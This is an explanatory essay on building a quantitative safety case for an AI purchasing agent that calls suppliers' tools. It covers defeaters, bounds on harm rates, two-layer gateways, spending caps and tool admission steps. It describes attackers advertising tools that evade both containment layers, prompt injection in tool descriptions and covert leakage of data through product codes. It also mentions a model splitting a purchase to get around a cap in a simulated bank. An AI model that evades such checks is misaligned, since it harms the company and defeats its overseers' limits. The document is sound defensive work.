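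- Calculation works out a number in one claim from the numbers in others.
- Evidence incorporation connects evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

The sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them rather than just suggest it. This usually requires a side-claim, an extra condition that the developer has to state and justify. If a developer splits a claim by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

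The method also separates what evidence measures from what it means. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, illustrate this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had the fewest bullet holes per square foot around the engine because most planes hit there did not return, so the low count did not show that engines needed little armour. A log of tool calls with no recorded harm has a similar weakness, because it would not include harm that nobody noticed.

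A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that an open defeater leaves the affected claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as a residual risk if it is small enough. Small risks add up, so a developer might accept ten of them but not a hundred.

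### A first version of the case

The company starts with the claim that its agent can safely use suppliers' tools. A concretion step turns this into the checkable top claim that a tool call has at most a 1 in 1,000 probability of causing harm.

In this safety case, harm means placing an order nobody requested, paying for goods that never arrive, or disclosing anything beyond what the company wants to buy. The setting consists of the current model, the five reviewed tools, the gateway, and suppliers' tools that run remotely. These definitions are easy to neglect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether the system included tools.

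The top claim rests on three sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 3 calls in 10,000 cause harm through a familiar tool | A log of 10,000 successive calls, all harmless |
| About 1.2% of calls go to a tool that the agent has never used | The same log, in which 120 tools appear exactly once |
| Containment fails for at most 5.8% of harmful new tools | Tests with hostile tools |

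Containment means the gateway stops a harmful tool from doing damage, for instance by removing private information from a call. The side-claim is that future calls will resemble those in the log.

The company needs 10,000 successive harmless calls, with none left out. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if the testers ignore the failures in between.

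### The calculation

The first sub-claim uses the rule of three, which also gave the library its limit of one in a thousand. If each call independently causes harm with probability *p*, the chance of *n* harmless calls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 calls, the bound is 0.0003.

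The second sub-claim uses the Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next call uses an unseen tool by dividing the number of tools seen exactly once by the number of calls:

120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

This works because a call removed at random from the log can stand in for the next call. For 120 of the 10,000 calls, the tool appears nowhere else in the log.

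Now suppose, cautiously, that every unseen tool is harmful, and write *q* for the share of these tools that containment fails to stop. The top claim then requires:

0.0003 + 0.012 × *q* ≤ 0.001, so *q* ≤ 0.0007 / 0.012 ≈ 5.8%

By the rule of three, the company could support this limit by testing 52 hostile tools and finding that none gets through.

The allowance for unseen tools is deliberately generous. The log includes the agent's first call to every tool in it, and all of those calls were harmless. If new tools behave like earlier ones, the 0.0003 covers them too, so the allowance matters only if future tools are worse.

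Other parts of the calculation are less cautious. The 1.2% is an estimate, not an upper bound. If the true share were 2%, the limit on *q* would fall to 3.5%. Each of the two upper bounds also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

These doubts add up quickly in longer arguments. Barrett and colleagues found that each part of a seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the simple methods behind that calculation for general use, because those methods don't account for how the sub-claims support the claim above them.

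### Two layers that may fail together

Suppose the gateway has two layers. One applies fixed rules to a tool's definition and inputs, and the other is a model that judges each call. Each misses 10% of hostile tools, so neither meets the 5.8% limit alone.

If the layers fail independently, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of hostile tools, and the total risk is:

0.0003 + 0.012 × 0.01 = 0.00042

If they miss exactly the same tools, the second layer adds nothing:

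0.0003 + 0.012 × 0.10 = 0.0015

The company meets its target in the first case and misses it in the second, although each layer has the same score in both. To meet the target, the second layer may miss at most 58% of the tools that get past the first, since 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058.

As with Chrome's planner and critic, the useful test is how well the second layer catches attacks that the first layer misses. If the first layer misses ten hostile tools and the second catches all ten, we can be 95% confident that the second layer misses fewer than 26% of such tools. This small test would be enough, provided the ten tools resemble the ones the agent will meet.

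### Looking for defeaters

The company then asks people who did not write the case to attack it. They find four defeaters:

| Defeater | Type | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would notice only half of all harmful calls | Undermining | The first bound doubles to 0.0006, and the limit on *q* falls to 3.3% |
| One logged call told a chair supplier about an employee's back operation | Rebutting | With one harmful call, the first bound rises to 0.00047, and the limit on *q* falls to 4.4% |
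| The calls came from only 500 sessions, and one mistake can affect a whole session | Undercutting | The first bound could be as high as 3/500 = 0.6% |
| An attacker can choose which tool the agent finds | Undercutting | No bound remains |

*Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each doubt, including what triggers it, how the developer monitors it and what risk remains. The company can address the first two doubts by checking a random sample of calls more carefully and by keeping the text of staff requests away from suppliers' tools. For the third doubt, it could collect 10,000 harmless sessions instead of 10,000 harmless calls.

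The fourth is much more serious, because it contradicts the side-claim that future calls will resemble past ones. An attacker can study the agent, find a kind of tool that both layers miss, and advertise it with very low prices. The 5.8% limit is an average over the company's test tools, but the attacker needs only one tool that works. If all the unseen tools were of this kind, the risk would be:

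0.0003 + 0.012 × 1 = 0.0123

This is 12 times the target, and the low prices could also push the share of unseen tools above 1.2%. A longer log of harmless calls would not help, because a million of them would reduce the first term to 0.000003 but leave the second unchanged.

Testing is also too slow for very strict targets, even when nobody is attacking. To show a risk below one in a million, the company would need three million harmless calls, which would take more than 16 years at 500 calls a day. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that an aircraft meets its limit for catastrophic failures.

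### Replacing the probability with limits on consequences

The company cannot predict which tools an attacker will offer, but it can limit the agent's actions after it uses them. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case mention an incident at the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty code in August 2012. The code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. A working limit on total orders, enforced by separate software, could have stopped the losses much earlier.

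The company's new top claim is that, whatever tools the agent finds and whatever they return:

- the agent can never have more than $5,000 of orders that no person has reviewed;
- staff can cancel any order until the next working morning;
- the agent cannot open payroll, staff records or email.

The order system enforces the spending cap by refusing any order that would take the total since the last review above $5,000. The cap covers all suppliers together, so the agent cannot avoid it by splitting a purchase, as a model did in the simulated bank. The total must also carry over from one session to the next. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks cumulative cost across the turns of a session, which would not be enough if an agent could reset the total by starting a new session.

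The cancellation rule depends on a delay in the company's own system. A supplier's promise of free returns would be much weaker evidence, since a dishonest supplier could ignore it. Under the new claim, the full $5,000 is still a possible loss, because the office manager might not notice a bad order in time.

Payroll data is safe because the agent's account has no permission to open it. A filter on outgoing data would be less reliable, because even a supplier's tool that accepted only one of 10,000 product codes and a quantity from 1 to 100 could receive about 20 bits per call (log₂ 1,000,000). A misled agent could then leak about 250 characters in 100 calls.

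This version needs a different side-claim, namely that the three limits cover every serious loss. The company could support it with a hazard analysis like the one Doshi and colleagues applied to a calendar agent. The analysis might show that the agent could sign up for a three-year subscription at $40 a month. That is a $1,440 commitment, but only the first $40 would count toward the cap. The order system should therefore refuse recurring purchases.

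The analysis might also reveal a gradual loss. If a supplier's tool made the agent overpay by 5% on $200,000 of orders a year, the company would lose $10,000, twice the cap, even though a person had reviewed every order. The company could compare a sample of prices with those at other shops every three months and accept the residual risk.

The evidence now consists mostly of tests of the company's own software. Testers can place two orders at the same moment to see whether both are approved when their total exceeds the cap, try to open payroll from the agent's account, and check that the order system refuses every order when it cannot read the running total. The software might still fail, so the argument still relies partly on probability. But these tests do not go out of date whenever a supplier publishes a new tool.

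### What happens when a tool appears

The limits restrict the damage from a bad tool, but the company would still prefer the agent not to use one. When the gateway discovers a new tool, it follows these steps:

1. **Hold.** The gateway keeps the tool's description away from the model, in case it contains a prompt injection.
2. **Check.** The gateway confirms that accounts staff have verified the supplier and its bank details, and that the tool runs on the supplier's computers. The tool may accept only a product code, a quantity and the office's postcode, and it may offer only prices. If the supplier provides an independently checked summary of the tool's effects, the gateway compares that with the rules too.
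3. **Refuse by default.** If any check fails or any information is missing, the gateway refuses the tool. The agent continues with its other tools and tells the office manager what it found.
4. **Try the tool under restrictions.** The gateway pins the definition and allows 50 calls. The first ten ask about products whose prices the company already knows. The manager must approve any order that relies on the tool's prices.
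5. **Decide.** A person decides whether to keep the tool.

Fifty harmless calls are compatible with a harm rate of up to 6%, and a hostile tool could cause no harm until the trial ends. The trial can therefore reveal a faulty tool, but passing it does not justify a higher spending cap.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran, 2026) similarly combines a review of tools before admission with checks during the task. Its evaluation used 16 tools, eight of them malicious, and 20 situations in which software had to decide whether to allow an action. The full set of rules classified all 20 situations correctly, but it did much worse without the rules on tool combinations and conformance. By the rule of three, 20 correct results are compatible with an error rate of up to 15%.

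The company also needs to decide in advance when to stop relying on its argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The purchasing agent's case is suspended automatically if:

- the order system accepts an order above the cap, or the agent opens a forbidden system;
- the office manager's weekly review is late;
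- the company changes the model, the gateway, the order system or the agent's permissions;
- more than 2.4% of a week's calls go to unseen tools, which is twice the expected share;
- somebody raises a credible defeater against one of the three limits.

During a suspension, the agent can search the catalogue but cannot place orders or use suppliers' tools. In this version of the case, a single order above the cap shows that the claim is false, so gradual updates to confidence, like those for the cone-detecting car, would suit the first version better.

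### Whether one layer can be enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of safeguards is sufficient for an agent. In their design, each layer has an assume-guarantee contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a certain probability. That guarantee then serves as the next layer's assumption. Their main example is a robot in a care home, but the layers have rough equivalents for the purchasing agent:

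- The user layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules before the agent observes the world. Here, it would check that an authorised employee requested the goods.
- The operational layer checks whether the developer has approved the agent for current conditions. It would confirm that the supplier is still approved and the budget is open.
- The functional layer enforces limits while the agent acts. It would keep the total below the cap.

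All three guarantees must hold for the system to count as safe, so the layers form a chain. The two layers in the company's gateway are backups, because either one can stop a hostile tool. Shared failures have opposite effects in the two designs. If there are two layers and each fails 10% of the time, the system fails at these rates:

| Design | Layers fail independently | Layers fail in the same cases |
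|---|---|---|
| Backups: either layer can prevent the harm | 1% | 10% |
| Chain: both layers must work | 19% | 10% |

A developer who adds a layer must therefore establish which design it belongs to before multiplying any failure rates.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate their chain with success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Without knowing how the failures overlap, a developer can guarantee only:

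0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

If each layer makes the next one's work easier, the example from Bensalem and colleagues gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. Both figures are far below what the purchasing agent's original target requires. They describe their formulas as targets for certification, because nobody can yet estimate the inputs reliably when each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones.

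The paper's formula for a lower bound on safety also needs correcting, because with the paper's own numbers it gives 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826. The formula adds back the cases in which two layers fail together but does not subtract those in which all three fail.

The argument for three layers is that the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can check the user's intentions before the agent acts, but it can check current conditions only after observing them, and the agent's actions only as they happen. According to an appendix, which makes a weaker claim than the title, certification with a single layer is logically possible, but any design that meets three requirements must contain the three stages, either openly or hidden inside one component.

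One of these requirements is to check an agent's intentions before it acts, because physical actions are usually irreversible. This reason applies only partly to the purchasing agent. The company can check an order in the afternoon and cancel it before the next morning, but it cannot take back information the agent has already sent to a supplier.

Whether one layer is enough depends on the claim. To show that unreviewed orders never exceed $5,000, the company needs only the cap. The order system does not have to check who requested the goods or whether the supplier is honest. This is a counterexample to the broad version of the three-layer claim, but it covers only a limit on losses, and safe operation might include more.

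The cap cannot show that the agent buys the right things. *SecureGARD* (2026) argues that checks on permissions and inputs cannot verify an action's semantic prerequisites, the facts that must be true for the action to make sense. An order for 20 chairs could satisfy every permission and spending rule even if the company received 20 chairs for the same request yesterday. To prevent a duplicate order, the company needs information about both the request and current stock.

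A single order system could check the request, the stock and the total. Bensalem and colleagues would count this as three layers inside one component, which makes their claim hard to refute but also reduces it to advice about auditing. The advice is sound, since testers can find a faulty check more easily if they can run it separately. The company also has reason to include all three checks because an agent could order $5,000 of unwanted toner every week without exceeding the cap.
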